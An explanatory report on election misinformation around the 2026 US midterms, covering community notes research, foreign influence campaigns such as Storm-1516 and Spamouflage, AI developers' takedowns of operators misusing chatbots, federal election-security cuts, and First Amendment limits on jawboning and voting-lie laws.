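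In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, comparing those that received one with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 percent and views by about 14 percent. Over a post's whole life, though, notes reduced reposts by only 11 to 12 percent and views by under 6 percent. The two repost figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note appeared. Adding notes sooner could therefore reduce the spread much more, even if the notes were no better.

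For *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about elections. Users had proposed accurate notes for 209 of them that X did not show to everyone, and those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. The group chose posts that fact-checkers had already found false, so the result can't be applied to all political posts, but notes should have been easiest to write for these posts.

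The figures for the 2026 midterms are rougher. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, traced 27 false claims to 382 appearances on 12 platforms, 55 percent of them on X. The news agency AFP reported NewsGuard's finding that 93.1 percent of false midterm claims on X had no note, but not how NewsGuard calculated it. No whole number out of 27 comes to 93.1 percent, so the percentage must be based on something other than the 27 claims, perhaps individual posts. Neither percentage measures how many people saw the claims.

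Researchers have studied Meta's notes less because the company has released less data. In September 2025 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, said that contributors had written 15,000 notes since the launch and that 6 percent had been published. Meta also decided not to reduce the reach of posts with notes, so a false post that a fact-checker would once have pushed down the feed now keeps its full reach even if contributors agree that it is misleading.

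Volunteers who write community notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, which Meta had helped to fund. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) found that notes on X cite fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier research had estimated. A platform could sensibly use both, with notes covering a wide range of posts and paid fact-checkers handling urgent or divisive claims. TikTok did roughly this in 2025, when it announced Footnotes while still working with fact-checkers.

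### The Mullin letter to Meta

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat whose district includes Meta's headquarters, criticized these changes in the letter to Zuckerberg he released on August 17, 2026. He and his colleagues called Meta's approach to the election "inadequate". According to Graham, they objected to the end of fact-checking, the growing use of AI to review risks with less human oversight, and the amount of AI-generated content on Meta's platforms. IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026) reported that they also argued that community notes shifted fact-checking to users who may lack the time or expertise.

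Besides requesting a comparison of staff and budgets with earlier elections, they asked about Meta's rules for deepfakes and for accounts that impersonate politicians, and whether paid influencers must disclose who funds them. They also asked whether election officials had a dedicated channel for reporting posts, how long Meta took to remove deceptive content, and how effective the notes were. Meta had until September 18 to answer, and no reply is publicly known.

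Some of the information the letter requested was already public. Meta's 2026 statement describes the company's rules for disclosing AI in political ads and its labels for other AI content. But it does not give removal times or results for community notes, which the letter also requested.

The lawmakers' examples fit their complaint less well. One was "Emily Hart", a fake conservative influencer whom a medical student in India had reportedly created with AI. Fact-checkers rate claims, so they might not have caught an account whose main deception was its identity. Instagram eventually removed it for fraudulent activity. Another example was a National Republican Senatorial Committee ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico appeared to speak to the camera. The old program exempted political parties as well as politicians, so fact-checkers would probably not have rated the ad. A false post by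 an ordinary user about polling hours or late ballots would have been a better example of what Meta gave up.

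## Finding and stopping foreign influence campaigns

On October 20, 2026, the day Nextgov reported the October letter, two videos appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. The account that posted them was about a month old and had few followers. A fact-checker could have shown that the accusation was baseless, but not who made the videos or why. Within three days, several research groups traced the videos to the Russian operation Storm-1516, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

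### From a suspicious account to a named campaign

An investigation usually begins with one odd account or an outside tip. Tips come from users, other companies, researchers and governments, and many lead nowhere. In 2020 the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, sent 15 election tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group. Renée DiResta, who helped run the group, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that it thought only nine were worth raising with a platform.

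Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same operator. Accounts that log in from the same internet address or device probably share one. The profile of the account that posted the Talarico videos showed a US location, but X had flagged it as possibly using a proxy, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's real location. The flag proves little by itself because many ordinary people use VPNs.

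Timing was a better clue. Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately, and Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, flagged all of them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. All three had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who might pass them on to a real audience.

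One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. This suggests a motive, but it doesn't show that Russia paid for the post. Prosecutors can trace payments further than researchers can. In September 2024 they charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American influencers.

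The language operators use can also help identify them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese but asked for comments in English, and one group posed as Americans. A user in the other group called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Some users also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how to build believable personas and avoid detection on Facebook. These reports were much stronger evidence than the language of the instructions, because many innocent people write to ChatGPT in Chinese.

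Deciding who is responsible is harder. Investigators may know that one operator runs 50 accounts but not which country the operator is from, or they may know the country but not whether its government gave the order. OpenAI concluded that one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, but it could not identify the other group's employer. One X account in the second case had shared the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI judged the overlap too weak to prove a connection.

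Linvill attributed the new videos to Storm-1516 based on the operation's history. It often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces, and the accounts that spread the new videos had also spread its earlier ones. The attribution is likely but not certain, since another group could copy the method or hire the same influencers.

People without such evidence are often too quick to see foreign bots. In the fall of 2026, a claim went viral that strikes on data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots in online discussion of the MAGA movement and right-wing parties in Europe. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, reports no notable decline in activity.

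Once a platform is confident, it tries to remove the linked accounts together, because any that remain can continue the campaign. By late on October 21, X had suspended the account that first posted the Talarico videos and one of the three large accounts, while the other two had deleted their posts. Publishing the findings helps other companies look for the same operators, but it also shows the operators how investigators caught them, so companies often withhold some technical details.

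### Behaviour as the ground for removal

Platforms usually remove these accounts for deceiving people about who runs them. Meta's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" covers accounts that work together and rely on fake identities to mislead others, even if everything they post is true.

In the data center campaign that OpenAI exposed, fake Americans complained that AI was raising electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. Many real Americans have the same complaint, and they could still make it after the impostors were banned. A ban on the claim itself would have silenced them too.

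A rule about behaviour is also easier to apply evenly, because companies do not have to decide whether an American message is better than a Russian one. DiResta (2026) recalls in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that by August 2022 Twitter and Meta had removed well over 100 accounts from pro-Western campaigns with links to the Pentagon.

But a rule against fake identities has gaps. Campaign volunteers who all post the same slogan can look like a bot network, although they are honest about who they are. An influencer who secretly takes foreign money has a genuine account and hides only the payment. An American who believes a Russian fake and shares it doesn't break the rule either. On October 27, a week after the Talarico videos appeared, copies of them and of a similar video were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting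 real people* (2026). To remove those copies, a platform also needs a rule against deceptive AI content.

### What each investigator can see

A platform can see its accounts' internet addresses, login patterns, devices and connections to one another, which outside researchers cannot see. But it may not notice that the people running those accounts also run accounts on other platforms. Researchers can compare public posts across platforms, so they sometimes find parts of a campaign that a company has missed.

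An AI developer may see a campaign's work before anyone posts it, while a social network would see only the finished posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those reports exposed activity nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

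The developer can no longer see what operators do when they switch to another company's model or run one on their own computers. OpenAI acknowledged in June that Chinese strategy emphasises locally run Chinese models. Its reports therefore describe the operators who chose ChatGPT, who may be less careful than the rest.

An intelligence agency can intercept messages and recruit informants, so it may learn who ordered a campaign, which login records cannot establish. By September, US intelligence agencies had concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin authorised the operation against the midterms, according to a New York Times report summarised in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026).

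Agencies can also correct a misleading impression left by public evidence. Most of the known Russian videos attacked Democrats, but Himes and Warner told reporters on October 21 that a classified report showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. The public cannot check this claim because the report is secret.

### Campaigns aimed at the 2026 midterms

Russia ran at least two campaigns against midterm candidates, and a Chinese network posted about the election. The table combines NPR's account of Storm-1516 with figures from The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) and Tang's *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

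| Campaign | Methods and use of AI | Accounts or posts found | Measured audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516, Russia (Talarico videos) | Fake accusations, probably AI-made, spread by bots and influencers | One original account, 15 bots and three large accounts | About 857,000 views of one video in 24 hours; over 1.3 million for one post by October 23 |
| Matryoshka, Russia | AI deepfakes of celebrities under news logos | At least eight posts with 16 videos on September 11 and 12; number of accounts unknown | Up to 200,000 views in an hour, inflated by bots; almost no likes or reposts |
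| Spamouflage, China | Accounts posing as US voters; no AI use reported | Six accounts described | Unknown; one account had over 200,000 followers |

Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the Matryoshka network after the Russian nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. The network posts the same material on several platforms at once and uses the logos of well-known news outlets. In September it put CNN's logo on clips in which Julia Roberts and other celebrities seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Scores of other clips falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

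Storm-1516 probably also made a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The newscast used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". A fake like this can damage a private person's reputation even if it changes no votes.

Linvill told NPR that the Russian groups had used the same approach in half a dozen other countries in the previous six months. In September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described a Russia-aligned operation against candidates in both the US midterms and German state elections. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the new videos, but it has previously denied interfering in US elections.

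The Chinese case came to light very late. On October 29, Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* that public reporting had not identified visible Chinese activity aimed at the election. She warned that few researchers had examined WeChat, a messaging app popular with Chinese-speaking Americans, or Chinese AI models. The next day, Graphika published its findings about Spamouflage on X. Four of the accounts had a history with the network and now promoted personas styled as Trump supporters. The account with over 200,000 followers presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, and Graphika could not tell whether it had been hijacked or sold. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy said that China "has never and will never interfere" in US elections.

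### From views to votes

A large campaign can have almost no audience. As DiResta puts it, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted that year's midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84 percent) got no likes.

View counts are weaker evidence than likes or replies from real people. One person can view a post several times, and Matryoshka used bots to inflate its counts. Its videos could gain 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, which is not how a popular video normally spreads. No one has shown that Storm-1516's view counts were fake, but no one has published how many of its viewers were human or how many could vote in Texas.

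Even with generous assumptions, the effect of one video may be small. Suppose the 857,000 views came from different Americans spread evenly across the country. About 9 percent of Americans live in Texas, so roughly 77,000 Texans would have seen the video. If all of them voted and the video worked as well as the average political ad that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested, which moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, it would have changed about 540 votes in a state where more than 8 million people voted in the 2022 midterm. The true number could be higher, because an accusation of sexual assault could be far more damaging than an ordinary ad and the video kept spreading after the first day. It could also be zero, because the 0.7-point effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

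Linvill thinks Russian operators mostly reinforce what people already believe, so they may not be trying to change minds. Lisa Kaplan, founder of Alethea, which measured the video's views, told NPR that late posts are meant to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. No published study appears to have measured either effect in 2026. Himes also stressed that there was no sign of foreign governments interfering with the voting process itself.

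Linvill was blunter about Spamouflage, which he said had "no chance" of swaying a real political conversation. He considered it more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad who criticise Beijing. A platform that judged the network only by its effect on elections could overlook that harm.

More AI does not necessarily make a campaign more successful. OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread, to six, for a campaign that prompts a policy response or calls for violence. One of the Chinese groups OpenAI exposed in June used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons, and OpenAI rated it one. It rated the Russian campaign it exposed in October five, the highest of any operation it had disrupted. That campaign targeted Latin America, not the midterms, and ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently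 did not know they worked for Russians. Much of what the center published seemed to be the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

### What the federal government cut, and why

Until 2025 companies and election officials could get help from several federal bodies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, under President Obama. Most of the rest of this support system dates from President Trump's first term, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026). Norden, who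 directs the Brennan Center's work on elections, gave the statement at a forum held by House Democrats.

| Body | Work before 2025 | Change | Administration's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and gave companies leads | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources for more urgent work and prevent political misuse of law enforcement |
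| CISA's election work | Security checks, threat briefings and public warnings | CISA dismissed staff or put them on leave and cut services from early 2025 | The agency had strayed from its mission into judging misinformation |
| Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) | Shared warnings among election offices | DHS ended its funding in early 2025 | To save money and remove redundant work |
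| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced its closure in August 2025 and planned to move its core functions elsewhere in her office | It was redundant, and the previous administration had used it to justify censorship |

An incident in 2020 supports the censorship argument. The FBI warned Facebook that year about a possible Russian disinformation operation involving the Biden family. When the New York Post published a story based on Hunter Biden's laptop that October, Facebook temporarily showed it to fewer people. The story was not Russian disinformation, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the company should not have demoted it. A government warning can therefore help suppress genuine news even if no official asks a company to remove it.

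DiResta disputes that this was how the system normally worked. She writes that the Global Engagement Center didn't ask anyone to censor anything in any of its 15 tips in 2020, and that the platforms made their own decisions. She has a stake in the dispute, because the administration's allies accused her research group of censorship.

The administration's reasons fit some of the cuts better than others. If officials were pressuring platforms, it made sense to limit what they could say about posts by Americans. Courts have also considered that question. But CISA's checks of election offices' computers had nothing to do with speech. The EI-ISAC cut can be justified only by the claim that its services were redundant, which is hard to reconcile with how few local officials say that anyone has replaced them.

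### Briefings, warnings and $39.6 million

Congress also found it harder to learn about threats. In February 2026 Warner and Padilla complained that Gabbard had not answered their September 2025 request for a briefing. Her office had also failed to publish a declassified assessment of the 2024 election, though it had published them after earlier elections, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Padilla Demand Gabbard, Intel Officials Brief Senate on Election Security* (2026).

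On June 10 the two senators and Gary Peters wrote again, to the heads of five departments and agencies. By then some Senate staff had received one briefing, on May 8, from the two officials in charge of election threats at Gabbard's office. The FBI and CISA had given none despite requests. The senators asked for regular staff briefings through the election and one for all senators by June 25 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations*, 2026). Banco reported for Reuters that Congress normally receives such briefings. It is unclear whether the full Senate got its briefing, but the classified report that Warner and Himes described in October shows that the agencies were still collecting intelligence and sharing some of it.

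All three senators were Democrats, but state election officials of both parties had similar concerns. In a March 11 letter, the board of the National Association of Secretaries of State asked the White House to make sure that federal agencies shared threat information with the states (NASS, 2026). Michael Watson, Mississippi's Republican secretary of state, signed it as the group's president. The board pointed out that in 2020 CISA and the FBI had warned election officials about Iranian hackers targeting them and voters. It also reported that CISA had paused new applications for security clearances, so a newly elected secretary of state might not be able to receive a classified warning.

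In its 2026 funding bill for DHS, Congress directed more than $39.6 million to specific election security work, including EI-ISAC and regional advisers for election offices. In September, Padilla and Morelle wrote that the administration had not distributed the money, McLaughlin reported. EI-ISAC had once been free, but after the cuts it offered only limited services to paying members, and the two lawmakers argued that poorer jurisdictions could not afford them. DHS and CISA did not immediately respond to NPR, and it is not publicly known whether they released the money before the election. Money released in September would have left election offices only two months to hire people or install anything.

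### Can companies replace the lost help?

Private researchers did well at identifying the Talarico videos. In October 2024 federal agencies took about a day to conclude that Russia was behind a fake video of Pennsylvania ballots being torn up. In 2026 Clemson, Graphika and Alethea attributed the Talarico videos to Russia within three days, and X had begun suspending accounts before then. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the new ones.

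But a joint statement from federal agencies might have persuaded more people. Much of what the public heard about the classified evidence in October came from Warner and Himes, two Democrats describing attacks mostly on Democrats, which gave sceptical Republicans an easy reason to dismiss it.

Companies are also a poor substitute for federal agencies because they can't intercept the orders behind a campaign or grant a state official a security clearance, and nobody requires them to warn a county clerk. States and nonprofits have taken over some of the work. At least 13 states have bought memberships in a related information-sharing center, and former CISA experts helped start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and advice. But only 6 percent of local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said state and local help had fully made up for the federal cuts.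 Norden argues that no state or civil society group can replace federal intelligence on foreign threats.

The companies' own cooperation has also shrunk, most clearly at X. Twitter used to regularly give outside researchers data on the networks it removed. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks, according to Washington Post reporting that DiResta cites. The now-closed Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part of such networks, including 81 linked to China.

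In 2026 X announced that it had taken down about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, its first public takedown in years. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, apparently including some from the network that OpenAI had exposed nearly three months earlier. X did not explain what the rest had done or how many people had seen their posts. Linvill reconstructed part of the activity and found essentially no audience. Without such research, politicians could cite the 200,000 figure as proof that China had manufactured American opposition to data centers.

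OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Besides its June and October reports, it disclosed another campaign of suspected Russian origin in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*. It also shared the October cases with the authorities. But OpenAI chooses what to publish, and its June report concerned attacks on its own industry, so outside researchers would ideally check the data.

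Meta still publishes threat reports, but no longer every quarter. Its report for the first half of 2026 revealed an Iranian campaign that the company had removed about six months earlier, in late 2025, according to *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026), a weekly bulletin on foreign propaganda. With the same delay, voters would not learn until spring about a campaign that Meta removed in October.

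## What Congress can ask, and what it can require

Meta could publish its findings about foreign campaigns sooner, but the October letter did not require it to, and no law required any company to answer. Padilla, Warner, Himes and Morelle were in the minority, so if a company ignored them, they could complain in public, propose a bill or try to persuade a Republican chair to investigate.

### After January 3, 2027

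Once Democrats control both chambers, their committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. The four signers are the senior minority members of their committees, so they would normally become chairs when control changes. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone. Senate committees usually need the senior minority member's agreement or a majority vote, so Republicans could delay a Senate subpoena but couldn't block it if the committee's Democrats voted together.

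A subpoena could obtain much of what the companies have kept private, such as the staffing figures that Mullin requested from Meta or the replies to Lawler and Gottheimer, but it could not make Meta rehire fact-checkers or X delete a video. A subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, and finding out how election fakes spread in order to write a law about them would probably qualify. If a company refused to comply, the chamber could hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which might decline to prosecute. The chamber could also sue, but that can take months or years.

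Republicans have used the same power to investigate the opposite complaint. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed five large technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating posts.

By late November 2026, the most prominent investigation Democrats had promised was about the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls, not elections. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker also has categories for AI companies and for "Platforms, privacy and elections". As far as is publicly known, none of the four signers has announced an inquiry into the October letter's complaints.

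Passing a law will be much harder than issuing a subpoena. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes, so any new rule for platforms would need substantial Republican support.

### The case against such letters

Critics call this kind of request jawboning, meaning informal pressure by officials on private companies to change what speech they carry. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so X may delete a lawful post but a senator may not order X to delete it. Critics worry that officials can get the same result with a letter. A user whose post disappears may never learn that an official asked for its removal, and so have nothing to challenge in court.

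Several of the leading critics are Republican officials who fought the Biden administration in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Catherine Hanaway, Missouri's attorney general, said in her office's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, "Missouri will not allow politicians to police speech." The Louisiana Attorney General's Office wrote that the lawsuit had uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents about a censorship campaign directed by President Biden and his administration.

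The critics' argument applies to the October letter only if the signers have power over the companies, their request implies a threat, and the companies respond by suppressing lawful speech. The Supreme Court decided two cases in 2024 that bear on these conditions.

#### Power over the companies

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressuring insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. It alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In May 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may argue forcefully for a view, but may not threaten a private company with punishment to make it suppress someone else's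 speech.

Vullo could investigate and fine insurers herself, which none of the four signers could do to a technology company. *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) is a closer comparison. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon to complain that its search results promoted a book with false claims about COVID-19. The book's authors, its publisher and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had written the foreword, sued her. A federal appeals court refused to order her to retract the letter, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon.

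But Congress as a whole can tax the companies more, break them up or remove their legal protections. The signers were also senior members, and companies could see in October that the signers' party might soon hold the majority. The first premise is therefore partly true, though the signers' power was much less direct than Vullo's.

#### A request as a threat

After *Vullo*, a court looks at the whole exchange, including the official's tone, whether the official mentioned consequences and how the recipient understood the message. Warren had told Amazon that its conduct might be unlawful, but the appeals court treated her letter as an attempt to persuade.

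The publicly known details of the October letter don't include a threat. Padilla's announcement describes it as "urging" the companies. Warner called his letter "fairly testy", but a letter can be testy and not contain a threat. It would be a threat if the full text includes a warning that companies that refuse will lose a legal protection. A similar letter from a committee chair in 2027 should also be read more sceptically, because the chair could follow it with a subpoena.

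#### Suppression as the result

*Murthy v. Missouri* concerned the third premise. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. A district judge ordered officials to stop, and an appeals court largely agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed that order in June 2024, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the majority found the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement. Even the strongest plaintiff, the anti-vaccine activist Jill Hines, could barely connect past restrictions to the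 government and could not show a substantial risk of future ones.

The majority in *Murthy* did not decide whether any official had broken the law. The three dissenters thought officials had, and called the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". The ruling therefore supports neither the claim that the Biden administration ran an illegal censorship campaign nor the claim that it behaved properly.

A user who blamed the October letter for a missing post would have the same difficulty showing that the platform acted because of the letter, rather than under its own rules, and was likely to do so again. The companies' past behaviour would help the lawmakers' case. Four signatories of the 2024 tech accord ignored Warner's questions that year without any known penalty, though Warner was then in the majority and chaired a committee. But a standing requirement this hard to meet can also protect officials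 who did cause harm, since users rarely see the messages between officials and platforms.

Even a plaintiff with a strong coercion claim may not win any money. When *Vullo* returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

#### The lawmakers' reply

Members of Congress have free speech too, and their constituents expect them to speak up when a company breaks a promise. Padilla publicised the October letter, so critics could object to it and companies could refuse in public. It also asked companies for broad efforts and, as far as is known, did not ask them to remove any particular person's post. That makes it quite different from an official privately sending a platform a list of accounts.

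This is a good defence of the letter, but a weaker defence of some of the ways companies could respond to it. "Strengthen your safeguards" can mean showing people the right election date or hiding an argument about election fraud. The signers could have eased concerns about their partisan interest by recruiting a Republican to sign and by stating that they were not asking anyone to remove lawful opinions.

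### How the *Murthy* litigation ended

The case went back to the district court, but by then the defendants' interests had changed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censorship. One plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, left the case to run the National Institutes of Health, which was one of the defendants.

The two sides settled in March 2026, and Judge Terry Doughty accepted their agreement on March 25, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish platforms that don't suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts. It also bars them from directing or vetoing platforms'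 moderation decisions. The decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, lasts 10 years.

The decree does not bind Congress, and it covers only the plaintiffs' posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. If an agency violates it, the plaintiffs must give the agency 15 business days to fix the violation, which is longer than the time between the October letter and the election. The judge can then order the agency to retract the statement but cannot impose a fine. The agencies may still call a post inaccurate and give platforms "information that the companies are free to use as they wish". CISA could therefore tell Facebook that a post has the wrong election date, as long as it makes no threat.

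The parties also agreed that the settlement was not an admission of anything, and the decree reports the accusations without accepting them. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general. His office's press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), wrongly claims in a subheading that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans’ Protected Speech". Some critics of censorship were disappointed by the settlement, including the Brownstone Institute, which campaigned against pandemic restrictions and called the government's concessions "decorative".

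DiResta argues that the government's side "wanted to lose" because the administration agreed with the people suing it. A second settlement, in April, limits the State Department much more. Until January 2036, the department may not fund or promote tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" the lawful speech of Americans or domestic media, though it can still work on foreign threats. The lawsuit behind it, brought by The Daily Wire and others, ended before any court ruled on their main claims.

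### Pressure to moderate less

Since 2025, much of the federal pressure on companies has instead discouraged content moderation. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms restricted users because of their opinions or affiliations. In June it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the condition that the new company would not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers over their politics. Advertisers had used such boycotts to press platforms to remove offensive content.

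The administration's supporters can argue that these steps protect speech from companies that have too much control over it, but platforms and advertisers also have free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the government cannot simply rebalance. The FTC can investigate companies, so its criticism fits the first premise of the jawboning argument far better than a letter from four minority members does.

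The administration has also pressed companies to remove material. In October 2025 Apple withdrew ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. The administration argued that the app endangered officers, while its developer considered it protected speech. Anyone who objects to officials asking for removals should apply the same test to that demand. According to DiResta, Public Knowledge argued that the *Murthy* decree misses where the risk of jawboning now lies.

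In October 2026, the Democrats who wanted stronger election safeguards could not punish a company for refusing, but agencies suspicious of moderation could open an investigation. This imbalance may partly explain why some companies have done less, although Meta gave other reasons for its changes.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress could turn some of the letter's requests into law, but any such law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to claim falsely to have won a military medal. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling reason for the restriction and that nothing less restrictive would work.

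The other main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of something a user posted. A voter who missed the election because of a false post on Facebook might be able to sue the person who wrote it, but not Facebook. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and it probably protects AI developers less when their own chatbot writes a false election date, though that is disputed. Congress can amend Section 230, but states cannot override it.

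### Bans on lying about how to vote

A ban on deliberately giving voters the wrong election date or polling place once looked like the safest of these laws. In a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

Minnesota has such a law. It applies within 60 days of an election to anyone who, intending to stop someone from voting, spreads information they know is materially false. The Minnesota Voters Alliance believes that people convicted of felonies cannot vote until they complete their sentences, including any supervised release, but state law lets them vote once they leave prison. The group sued because it feared the state would punish it for stating its view.

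The Minnesota Attorney General's Office defended a district court ruling that the group was in no danger, because people who believe what they say are not knowingly lying. But a county had already filed a claim against the group under the law. On August 20, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ordered the lower court to protect the group from enforcement of this provision while the case continues (Stras, 2026, *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*).

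Judge Stras concluded that there is no historical exception for false statements about voting. Fraud is unprotected because someone relies on the lie and is harmed, but a person can break Minnesota's law without deceiving any voters. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and it failed. The state knows how to reach everyone on supervised release, so it could have told them their rights instead of threatening the group. The law also did not cover some harmful lies, such as telling 16-year-olds that they can vote. Because any injured person can sue, political opponents could use the law to harass each other.

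Stras read the Supreme Court's footnote as allowing a ban only where the First Amendment otherwise permits one. That makes every law of this kind less secure in those seven states. But the dispute in this case was partly about how to interpret Minnesota's constitution, and a claim that people with surnames from N to Z vote on Wednesday couldn't be a sincere constitutional interpretation. A false date posted the night before an election also leaves little time to correct it. A court could uphold a ban on that lie without contradicting most of what Stras wrote, particularly if the law applied only when someone had missed the chance to vote because of it.

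Federal prosecutors can already use a Reconstruction-era ban on conspiracies against people's rights. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey under it for posting fake advertisements that told Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message in 2016. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey knowingly joined a conspiracy. The court did not rule on whether the First Amendment protected the posts. Because the law requires a conspiracy, it does not cover someone who invents a fake voting method alone.

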